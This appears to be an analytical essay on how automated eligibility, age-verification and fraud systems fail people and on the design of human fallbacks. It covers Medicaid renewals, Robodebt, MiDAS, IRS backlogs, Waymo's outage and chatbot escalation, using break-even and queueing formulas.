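An adult can fail an age check even when nobody doubts their identity. Services may estimate age from a face, infer it from how a person uses the service, or read a date of birth from a document. Estimates have a margin of error, so operators that want to keep out children often set the threshold well above the legal age. "Challenge 25", a rule borrowed from British shops that sell alcohol, requires anybody who looks under 25 to prove they are at least 18.

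Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between demographic groups are falling in the newest age-estimation programs. In May 2026 the leading program on NIST's Challenge 25 test, from the company Dermalog, had a false positive rate of 1.7%, meaning it wrongly passed few under-age people. That rate does not count the adults whom the program sends to another check.

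The invented example below shows how many there could be. It assumes the software's estimates are right on average and normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years.

| Real age | Sent to another check, threshold 18 | Sent to another check, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 63% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% |
| 24 | 2% | 63% |
| 30 | Almost none | 5% |

With a threshold of 18, more than a third of 17-year-olds pass the check. Raising the threshold to 25 stops nearly all of them, but it also sends nearly every 20-year-old to the fallback. Access for young adults then depends on the fallback, and those without a passport or driving licence bear most of the burden of protecting people slightly younger than themselves.

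An adult wrongly judged to be under 18 can lose some or all of a service until the mistake is corrected, depending on the operator. When OpenAI announced age prediction for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that it would give people the under-18 version if it was unsure of their age, and that adults would be able to prove theirs. When the system came into use in early 2026, misjudged adults kept the restricted version until they passed a selfie check by Persona, a verification company. Anthropic, which also uses Persona, lists under-age use among its reasons for banning an account. According to the Claude Help Center, people who think a ban is wrong have to log in to the banned account and fill in an appeal form, so a misjudged adult can lose the whole service until someone reads the appeal.

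Laws have made these checks common. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography to use highly effective age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods including facial age estimation, photo ID, and checks through a bank or mobile network. Sites can choose which to offer, so an adult who fails one method may have no alternative. Since December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms there cannot make government ID the only way to prove age, which protects adults who have no ID or do not want to hand it over.

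### When the appeal exposes the documents

People have good reasons not to want to send a photo of their ID to appeal a failed age check. In October 2025, Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that an attacker had broken into a contractor's customer-support system. It said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The contractor had been using the photos to review age-related appeals.

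The people at risk were users who had followed Discord's instructions for appealing a decision about their age. Users who passed the first check, or gave up after failing it, had no documents in the appeals system. A completion rate would not measure this harm, because an adult who won their appeal would count as a success even if a thief had a copy of their passport. In the burden formula, this loss of privacy is part of t, the cost of trying the fallback, and it can happen long after the operator has closed the case.

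An operator can reduce the risk by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. For biometric data such as selfies, Temoshok and colleagues require a public deletion process and a default retention period. Anthropic leaves ID pictures and selfies on Persona's systems and looks at them there when it reviews an appeal, which avoids making a second copy. While Persona keeps the pictures, their protection depends on the contractor's security, as it did at Discord.

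### Does preventing fraud justify strict checks?

Companies that sell identity checks argue that without them there would be fraud on a huge scale. In its comments on a draft of NIST's standard, ID.me called the selfie, combined with a liveness test and a search for duplicate faces, the critical step in stopping fraud. The company argued that if the country saved the $200 billion to $500 billion a year that federal programmes lose to fraud, it could spend some of the money on helping people who had trouble with the check.

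The premise is too generous because the estimate covers fraud across federal spending, including kinds a selfie cannot detect, such as a contractor's false invoice or a real claimant's lie about their income. Fatima and colleagues also don't establish how much identity fraud the checks stop, since Hedgehog may or may not have been better than Marmot at catching impostors. In Jharkhand, authentication alone did not measurably reduce leakage.

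Still, ID.me is right that savings from preventing fraud could pay for a good fallback, and rough figures suggest they could do so many times over. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit worth $5,000, and 5,000 of them are impostors. The check stops 93% of the impostors, which saves $23.3 million. Like Marmot, it also rejects 10.5% of the 95,000 legitimate applicants, or 9,975 people. If only half of them get through the fallback, the rest lose $24.9 million, more than the check saves. If 90% get through, the rest lose $5 million.

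A $30 call with a trained referee for everyone the check rejected, including impostors, would cost about $440,000, less than 2% of the saving. The calls become easier to afford as fraud losses grow, so an operator that cites fraud to justify a strict check can hardly cite cost as a reason to leave out the referee.

A better objection is that impostors can use the fallback too. According to Temoshok and colleagues, every type of remote check, including calls with staff, is somewhat vulnerable to forged video. They require staff to ask for unpredictable actions, such as moving an object between the face and the camera, which some disabled callers cannot do. In the invented example, if referees wrongly approved one in ten of the impostors the software had stopped, the fraud would cost $2.3 million, much less than the $19.9 million that legitimate applicants would gain if the completion rate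 rose from 50% to 90%.

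## Benefits systems: what people receive while a case is unresolved

A benefits agency may doubt a claim because an identity check failed, wage records do not match what the person reported, or a form was not returned. The agency then has to decide what the person receives until the doubt is resolved. It can keep paying while it checks, or stop paying until the person proves their case. For someone who lives on the benefit, this choice can matter more than how often the agency flags people by mistake.

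### A rule for choosing the interim state

Suppose a share p of the people whom a system flags are eligible. If the agency stops paying, each eligible person suffers a harm H, such as late rent, expensive borrowing or skipped medicine. If it keeps paying, it loses O on each ineligible person, where O is the overpayment it never recovers. Continuing to pay does less damage on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × O

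Equivalently, p must be greater than O/(H + O). With invented values of $400 for H and $500 for O, the break-even p is about 0.56. If 70 out of 100 flagged people were eligible, stopping everyone's payments would cause $28,000 of harm, while paying everyone would lose $15,000.

The rule uses averages, but harm is seldom spread evenly. Most of those 70 people might get through a month without the money while two of them lost their homes. The rule also counts a dollar lost by a government the same as a dollar lost by a poor household. It assumes that p stays the same whichever option the agency chooses, but more ineligible people may apply if they learn that payments continue during a check.

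O grows steadily with each payment, whereas H can jump when someone misses a rent payment or runs out of medication. Overpayments that the agency recovers don't count toward O, but they become debts for people who may not have known they were ineligible. The agency can also take an intermediate option, such as paying part of the benefit or paying for a fixed period. American banks, for example, often have to credit customers provisionally while they investigate a disputed electronic payment.

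### How Medicaid renews cover

State governments run Medicaid under federal rules and must regularly confirm that each member still qualifies. They first have to check data they already hold, such as wage records. If the data confirm that a person qualifies, the state renews their cover automatically. Otherwise the fallback is a form, which the person must return with any documents the state requests. *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that people who do not complete this process lose cover for a "procedural" reason, typically without the state having verified whether they were eligible.

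The form's usefulness depends on the notice that comes with it. A 2023 Colorado state audit found problems in 90% of the notices it sampled, according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid ‘Unwinding’ Decried as Biased Against Disabled People*.

For three years during the pandemic, states stopped removing people from Medicaid, and enrolment in Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program rose from 71 million to 94 million. Eligibility checks resumed in April 2023, a process known as the unwinding. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) found that by the middle of 2024 states had renewed cover for over 56 million people and ended it for over 25 million. About 17 million of those who lost cover (69%) lost it for procedural reasons.

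States had renewed 61% of the successful cases automatically. The rate was 90% or more in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island, but 11% or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. Families with identical records could therefore face very different amounts of paperwork depending on where they lived.

Nobody knows how many of the 17 million were still eligible. Georgetown CCF's *Breaking News CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023), by a research centre on children's health cover, cites a federal projection that 74% of the children who lost cover would still qualify. For members in general, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, assumes in *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) that about half of the people who lose cover for procedural reasons meet the programme's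 requirements. With a break-even p of 0.56, continuing cover is the better choice under the first estimate but not the second.

### The household error of 2023

In August 2023, CMS warned states that some of their systems were checking eligibility by household instead of by individual. If a state's records showed that two children qualified but left their mother's eligibility uncertain, the system should have renewed the children's cover and sent a form about the mother. Instead it sent a form about all three, and if nobody returned it, the children lost their cover despite qualifying. Children were most at risk because their income limits are generally higher than adults', according to CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023).

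Thirty states reported the fault. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. The agency told the affected states to pause procedural removals for these people unless the states could prevent further mistakes. In the seventh month of the unwinding, the share of renewals that states completed automatically rose from 57% to 68%. KFF attributes this rise partly to federal enforcement and partly to other changes in policy and procedure.

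The half-million figure excludes Texas, which rarely renewed anyone automatically. Texas had already ended cover for 500,000 to 750,000 children, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). Some of them may have been ineligible, but a count of faulty automatic checks is a poor measure of lost cover in a state that sends nearly everyone a form.

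### Applicants have no cover to keep

Continuing a benefit while a case is being checked helps only people who already receive it. Marie Noon, who has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis, applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. The state turned her down in September, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. Her case appears in NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a July 2026 investigation by KFF Health News.

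Noon qualified through a programme for disabled people who work, and the state should have counted only half her earnings. Her lawyer believes the computer system failed to identify her as disabled, although the state already had the information. When Noon phoned for help, state workers knew nothing about the programme. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and saw her doctor less often until the state approved her in January.

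The cause is still in dispute. Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. The lawyer's organisation hears of two or three similar denials a month. These reports suggest Noon's case was not isolated, but they cannot establish an error rate, because nobody has counted the disabled applicants whom the system handled correctly or those who never found a lawyer.

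An applicant can also end up with coverage that is nearly useless to them. Mental health providers in Michigan complained in 2024 that the system was moving disabled people into a plan limited to family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025, the software has had to check every other kind of coverage before it approves that plan. NPR reports that the state denies it made this change to correct an error.

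Restoring someone's cover cannot always undo the harm of losing it, and that harm can be far greater than the cost of any plausible overpayment to one person. Pradhan and Liss describe one such case in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*. A Tennessee mother named Davis lost her Medicaid in 2019, after the state moved its records to a new system that merged her family with another. A state official also blamed a worker's typing error from 2017. Davis got her cover back, but became pregnant before she could rebook the surgeries she had missed. She then developed preeclampsia, a leading cause of maternal death, and doctors had to induce labour.

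Governments pay for much of the technical repair, but delays in that work harm beneficiaries. KFF Health News found that changes to fix Deloitte-run systems often cost far more than the original contracts, and that the expense can delay the fixes.

### The work requirement of 2027

From 1 January 2027, some adults aged 19 to 64 will have to meet a work requirement to get or keep Medicaid. It applies mainly to the roughly 20 million people who qualify under the programme's expansion to low-income adults. They can meet it by working, volunteering or joining a work programme for 80 hours a month, studying at least half-time, or showing a monthly income of at least $580. The law exempts several groups, including pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or under, and people who are medically frail.

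CMS estimates that states can verify 56% of these adults from existing data. The other 44%, or 8.8 million people, will have to send in information, usually every six months. At two hours each time, this will take them 35.2 million hours a year, which CMS values at about $455 million.

The 56% figure may be optimistic because it comes from ordinary renewals in 2025, before any of these states had to check working hours for everyone in the group. Wage records can confirm a job, but they do not show that someone volunteers or looks after a disabled relative. CMS acknowledges that Medicaid's records do not currently include work status, education, disability or caring responsibilities. ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026) reports that at least six states will require documents from people who say they are too sick to meet the work requirement.

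If a state cannot verify someone, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply. Existing members keep their coverage during that time, but new applicants wait without it. States normally have 45 days to decide such an application, but CMS lets them take longer if the 30-day period would make them miss that deadline.

CMS's estimates allow the interim-state rule to be applied at two points. The agency expects 12% of the people subject to the requirement to fail it, and 7% of those who comply or are exempt to lose cover over paperwork. After exclusions, about 1.8 million people would lose cover for not meeting the requirement and 1.3 million over paperwork.

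| Point in the process | People | Share who comply or are exempt (p) |
|---|---|---|
| The state asks for information | 8.8 million | About 80% |
| The state ends cover | 3.1 million | About 42% |

The first percentage assumes that everyone who fails the requirement is among the 8.8 million. Most people who receive a notice are therefore eligible, but most of those who still haven't satisfied the state by the end of the response period are ineligible. With a break-even p of 0.56, the right policy would be to continue cover during the response period and then end it.

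But health insurance has different values of H and O. Federal and state governments spend about $10,000 a year on each adult in this group, or $830 a month. At a p of 42%, another month of cover is worthwhile if wrongly losing it would cost the average eligible person more than about $1,150. A healthy 25-year-old may lose nothing by going a month without cover, but the harm from one cancelled operation could outweigh the savings from ending cover for many such people.

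On 13 November 2026, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless period" until 30 June 2027. States that take it will check whether people meet the Medicaid work requirement, but will not deny or end cover solely because they don't. This extends the policy of paying during a check to new applicants. States have until 11 December to tell CMS what they will do, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026). In *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), KFF expects the delay to help many people who would otherwise have lost cover because they could not navigate the process.

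The delay also gives states a chance to measure p instead of assuming it. A state could follow up with a random sample of the people who failed the check to find out how many were working or exempt. Once the state starts ending people's coverage, those it most needs to ask will be harder to find.

### What happened in Arkansas

Arkansas introduced a similar requirement in June 2018, at first for people aged 30 to 49. It also required 80 hours a month, and for the first several months those who had to report could do so only online. More than 18,000 people lost cover by the end of the year. A federal judge halted the policy in March 2019.

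Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for a 2019 study of Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the Arkansas age group subject to the requirement, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. Employment did not rise significantly compared with groups not subject to it. More than 95% of the people affected appeared to meet the requirement already or to qualify for an exemption, and about a third had heard nothing about it.

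The Arkansas evidence is the best available on a requirement of this kind, but it covers only the first months of one state's programme. A longer trial might have led more people to find work. The new federal rules should also help, because states have to notify people in at least two ways and anyone who loses cover can reapply at any time, whereas Arkansas locked people out until the next calendar year. But the main failure in Arkansas was that eligible people did not report, and the new rules will require 8.8 million people to report.

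### The case for stricter checks

CMS projects that the requirement will reduce federal Medicaid spending by $350.3 billion over ten years and state spending by $41.6 billion. It argues that employment improves people's health and finances, and that Medicaid should prioritise the most vulnerable people. It also notes that people who enrolled fraudulently are unlikely to answer a request for documents. The pandemic years lend some support to stricter checks. Tolbert and Corallo emphasise the benefits of stable cover but accept that it also raises spending and keeps some ineligible people enrolled.

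However, because CMS multiplied the number of people losing cover by their average cost, about two-fifths of the projected federal saving, or $145 billion, comes from people it counted as compliant or exempt who would lose cover for procedural reasons. Some of them may have employer insurance and no longer need Medicaid. For the rest, the saving is the cost of care they were entitled to.

CMS also expects the policy to produce net benefits of about $52 billion a year by increasing work. This is difficult to reconcile with its own estimate of how many people will lose cover, which used survey data on what Medicaid members already do to estimate that between 75% and 81% would meet the requirement. To estimate the benefits, CMS started from the figure that at least half of able-bodied members do not work, and counted the gap between that and the compliance rate as new activity. If most people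 who comply were already working, studying or caring for someone, the benefits would be much smaller. The Arkansas results suggest this may be the case, but CMS did not use them in its estimates, on the grounds that earlier programmes were too different.

### Three systems that acted before checking

Medicaid continues existing members' coverage while it waits for a reply, but three other systems stopped payments or collected money based on a computer match. Like the Medicaid systems, these three compared records and applied fixed rules rather than using modern AI.

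Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claims with quarterly earnings reported by employers. It often spread those earnings evenly across the quarter, so a person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any human involvement. Michigan demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

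The state later reviewed the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. Michigan stopped making fully automated findings, refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

Australia made a similar mistake with annual figures. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took a person's yearly income from the tax office and averaged it over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the system would calculate a debt for the half of the year when she earned nothing. She might have to find payslips from several years earlier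 to disprove it. Before Robodebt, officials had often obtained this information from employers, so the scheme saved staff time largely by transferring the work to the people they accused.

The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. According to the Federal Court, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded or cancelled the debts, and the first class action added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$290 for each person who had paid. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in 2023 that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had left the government about A$565 million worse off.

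HMRC's Child Benefit scheme, which relied on flight records, also stopped payments before asking for proof. At least 59% of the families it stopped paying were eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot, where staff had checked payroll records first. If H and O were in the same proportion as in the invented example, the rule would favour stopping payments in the pilot but continuing them in the full scheme. The missing payroll check explains only part of the difference, because the eligible share in the pilot would still have been about 46% if staff had also contacted the 12% of families they screened out.

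Continuing to pay would have cost little. Child Benefit for one child is about £117 a month. With a 59% chance that a family was eligible, an extra month of payments was justified if wrongly stopping them did more than £81 of harm to the average eligible family. A family that had to borrow or miss a bill could easily have lost that much.

The table shows how harmful wrongly stopping payments would have to be, relative to the unrecovered overpayment, for continuing them to be the better choice.

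| Flagged group | Eligible or wrongly accused (p) | Keep paying if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit pilot | 39% | 1.56 × O |
| Child Benefit, full scheme | 59% | 0.69 × O |
| Children who lost Medicaid, federal projection | 74% | 0.35 × O |
| Adults asked for proof under the work requirement | 80% | 0.25 × O |
| People whom MiDAS alone accused of fraud | 85% | 0.18 × O |

The MiDAS figure measures eligibility less exactly than the others, because someone cleared of fraud could still have been overpaid by mistake. Even so, at that error rate, an agency could justify collecting before a case is resolved only if it thought a wrongful penalty did very little harm.

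The same calculation applies if a modern AI model does the flagging. A more accurate model would flag fewer eligible people, which lowers p and makes stopping payments look more reasonable. The eligible people it still flagged would be more likely to lose their income during the check, and staff who trusted the model might be slower to believe them. An agency could limit that harm by continuing payments for a short fixed period, provided it had enough staff to decide the case before the period ended.

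## Handing a case to a person: waiting times and the quality of the second decision

How many staff a fallback needs depends on how long people can safely wait, and waits grow much faster than the workload. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a team that works through its cases one at a time:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

W is the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, μ is the number of cases the team can close in a day, and λ is the number that arrive in a day. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the work each one needs varies at random (following an exponential distribution), and that the team takes them in order of arrival. The average number of open cases is λ × W. The table shows the results for a team that can close 100 cases a day.

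| Arrivals a day | Average time to completion | One case in 20 takes longer than | Open cases on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.15 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 0.6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 3 days | 99 |
| More than 100 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At 80 arrivals a day, the team has room for 20 more cases, so it soon catches up after a busy morning. At 99, it has room for only one more, so catching up takes much longer. The team cannot use quiet hours to get ahead, because nobody can work on a case that has not arrived yet.

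A small rise in the decline rate can therefore multiply the wait. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests a day and declines 0.80% of them, which sends 80 cases to a team that can handle 100. If the rate rises to 0.95%, the average wait is four times as long, and at 0.99% it is 20 times as long. Losing staff can have the same effect: with 95 cases arriving a day, a cut in capacity from 100 cases to 96 raises the average wait from 0.2 days to one day.

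The formula underestimates waiting times for two reasons. People who hear nothing tend to phone or write again, which gives a slow team more work. Failures also tend to arrive together, because one faulty update or power cut can affect thousands of users in the same hour. If 500 extra cases reached the team on a day when it normally got 80, the last of them would wait about five days, and the team would need 25 days to clear the backlog. The same 500 cases spread evenly over a year would barely change the average wait.

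### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

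Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. The company paused the service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

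This queue delayed passengers and other drivers who had no dealings with Waymo. The company attributes most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand at major junctions, but Waymo doesn't give the figures for requests, remote staff or response times that an outsider would need to work out the company's share. Stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars before others could move, which is difficult if they help each car separately. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, the first car could be unable to move until they free one much later in the queue.

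Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when the service was small, and it now tells the cars about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue by removing a human check, so its safety depends on how many mistakes the staff used to catch. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

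### The tax refund backlog

Some queues last for years. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has a unit for people whose identities thieves have used to claim false refunds. These cases start with a crime rather than a model's mistake, but the unit shows what happens when a human fallback receives more work than it can do. Kimery (2026), in *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases*, reported the size of the backlog in September.

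The IRS aims to resolve an identity theft case within 120 days. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the agency, checked 114 cases closed in the 2023 fiscal year and found that only four had met this target and that the average was 655 days. Of the cases that taxpayers had reported themselves, staff resolved 54% within 30 days of receiving them, and a few on the same day, according to FedScoop's *IRS mired in backlog of identity theft cases, report finds* (2026). The typical case therefore probably spent most of the 655 days waiting for staff to start work on it.

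The IRS paid about $124.2 million in interest on refunds delayed in this way between 2023 and 2025, so taxpayers in general share the cost. The interest does little for a household that needed the refund to pay rent the year before. Accounting Today's *After 'successful' season, new IRS problems loom* reports that 69% of those affected in 2023 had incomes at or below two and a half times the federal poverty level. The article also describes a second queue that, unlike the first, begins with software. IRS filters flagged about 2.1 million returns as possible identity theft, and the taxpayers had to prove their identity before getting their refunds. The agency typically takes several months to resolve these cases.

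The victims' backlog fell from 473,608 cases to 315,740 during the 2025 fiscal year. Average processing times may still stay high for some time, because closing the oldest cases adds the longest waits to the average. An operator that publishes only the average time for closed cases can seem to be getting worse while it recovers. It can also seem to be improving while it gets worse, if staff close the new, easy cases and leave the old ones open.

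Part of the problem was that the unit's staff had other duties. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent watchdog within the IRS, recommended that the agency stop moving these workers to the phones and other tasks in the busy tax season, the Daily Herald reported. *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) reported that the line for identity theft victims still answered only 19% of calls in the 2026 season. If every attempt had the same 19% chance of being answered, a victim would need about five calls on average to reach anybody, and the four unanswered calls would add to the load on the line.

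The IRS has since begun assigning some of the cases to its general customer service representatives. This raises μ, but the watchdog's office, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, warned that the representatives would need enough training and the right tools to track the cases. Shortening the queue is not worth making worse decisions if people then have to come back.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS assess how complex each case is and assign cases to staff sooner. The agency agreed, but said it would look into using AI for the sorting rather than take trained employees off their cases. Sorting can shorten the average wait without more staff. If one case needs an hour and another needs ten, and the short one goes first, they finish after 1 and 11 hours, an average of 6. In the other order they finish after 10 and 11 hours, an average of 10.5. But people with complicated cases may wait even longer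 unless the agency caps their wait. Using AI would also add another automated decision to the fallback, and a simple case mislabelled as complex would join the slower queue without the taxpayer knowing.

### What has to go with the case

Whoever takes over a case after an automated decline needs to know at least what the person asked for, what the system decided and why, what evidence it used, and what the person has tried since. Uber's support team could not see the photographs that Manjang was complaining about, so it could do little but repeat the decision.

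The IRS has detailed rules for handovers between staff but still loses much of the information. When an employee on the phone cannot resolve a problem, they fill in a referral form with the taxpayer's details, the tax period, the question and a proposed solution. Employees created about 516,000 of these referrals in fiscal year 2024. TIGTA's *The IRS Can Improve the Process Used to Refer Taxpayer Inquiries* (2026) found that the system deletes the form 60 days after the case closes and keeps only a written history. In a sample of 135 taxpayers, 33% of the histories lacked the rule that applied or the fax number that showed where the case had gone.

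Staff sending the form to another division had to choose from 151 fax numbers across 20 locations, and faxing it closed the case in the first system, even if nobody had helped the taxpayer. TIGTA asked the small business division for 54 forms. The division could not find 28 of them, and the other 26 lacked essential details such as the outcome or the closing date. A taxpayer who calls again may have to explain everything from the beginning to someone who cannot tell whether the first referral arrived.

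The IRS plans an inexpensive remedy. Its software will automatically record a number for each referral so that staff in different divisions can follow the same case. A chatbot or face-matching program could create such a record more easily than a busy employee, since it already holds the conversation or the photographs. The software would still have to record the reason for the decline, which many systems reduce to a short code.

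### Chatbots that do not let people out

Many customers now have to get past a chatbot to reach a member of staff. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, examined banks' chatbots in its report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. It warned that customers with an urgent problem could face "repetitive loops of unhelpful jargon" and be unable to reach a person. It also expected companies to have strong financial incentives to replace human support. Most of those chatbots were much simpler than today's language models, which can understand a far wider range of questions, but better models do not change the incentive.

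The IRS chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return gives scripted answers and does not use generative AI. In TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), auditors typed 53 words and phrases into the chatbot's search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot did not recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer, and sometimes it displayed computer code. The Spanish version had no search box, so Spanish speakers could only choose from a menu. The IRS says it has since corrected the answers and asked its supplier to add the search box.

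Taxpayers reach a live chat with IRS staff at the end of a chatbot session. Until March 2025, those who had not picked the options at the start that led to an identity check could not verify their identity later, so the employee could answer only general questions and had to send them to the phone line for anything about their account. The IRS then began testing a link that lets people verify their identity during the chat, although creating the necessary online account takes about 15 to 20 minutes.

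In 2023 and 2024, staff or the system recorded 54% of about 636,000 IRS chats as unresolved. The largest group of these, almost 137,000, were people who left before reaching anyone. The IRS leaves these abandoned chats out when it assesses the service, which raises the share of resolved chats from 46% to 58%. Even the 46% may be too high, because staff used one code, "resolved or deflected", both for people they had helped and for people they had sent to another part of the agency. All of these figures are rough, because the reports contained about 22,600 more outcomes than chats, and one listed a single employee as handling 603 chats at once.

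MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful, though people with a bad experience may be more likely to respond. TIGTA found that the chatbot it examined asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for improving the service, but officials neither collected nor read the replies.

Managers often judge a chatbot by how few of its users it transfers to staff, because each transfer costs money. The invented example below compares two versions of the same chatbot. One offers a transfer as soon as it cannot help, and the other hides that option behind several menus.

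| | Easy to reach a person | Hard to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 60 | 60 |
| Users who reach staff | 40 | 10 |
| Problems the staff solve | 36 | 9 |
| Users who give up | 0 | 30 |
| Transfer rate | 40% | 10% |
| Completion rate for the 40 users the chatbot could not help | 90% | 23% |

A manager with a bonus for a low transfer rate would choose the second version, even though it solves no more problems by itself and leaves 27 more people without a solution. It also saves three-quarters of the staff cost, so the operator gains from the users' loss. Counting the people who come back within a week or contact the company by another route would show some of the difference, but would miss those who gave up for good.

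The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked the IRS to measure whether taxpayers get an answer at their first contact. The IRS replied that it had already replaced its main telephone measure in January 2026 and also tracked speed, handling time and quality. Speed alone is a poor measure of quality. In 2025, auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS lines and judged that 52 of the callers (26%) had not received good service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*.

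### When a second decision is better than the first

A human review can add mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose a system declines 1,000 people and 100 of those decisions are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions, but also reverses 10% of the right ones, fixes 60 cases and spoils 90. If 300 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would fix 180 and spoil 70. In general, with q as the share of declines that are mistaken, c as the share of mistakes the reviewer corrects, and w as the share of correct decisions they wrongly reverse, review reduces the number of errors when

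q × c > (1 − q) × w

Wrongful declines and wrongful approvals may not do equal harm. If a wrongful decline costs someone their income and a wrongful approval costs an agency a small payment, a review can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors.

Reviewers who see the software's recommendation may simply follow it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. Advice from the fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

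The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment is strong evidence about people who approve or reject a recommendation on a case they have not seen before, but weaker evidence about a fallback in which the declined person can explain what went wrong and supply a new document, because the reviewer then has information that the software lacked. Little research compares the alternatives directly. Even in hiring, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that few studies had compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together.

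*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that people can catch a machine's mistakes. It examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A program gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault sometimes made it display the wrong one. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

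These two results probably differ partly because the reviewers had different information. A worker who has heard a caller describe a child's injuries has grounds to doubt a low score. A loan officer who sees only an application and a recommendation has much less information, and may not be able to recognise discrimination from a single case because it shows up as a pattern across many.

Michigan's fraud findings also suggest that human involvement can help and still be far from enough. Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the MiDAS software made alone. Cases were not assigned at random, so staff may have received the ones with better evidence. Even if staff were responsible for the whole difference, they still let through thousands of false accusations.

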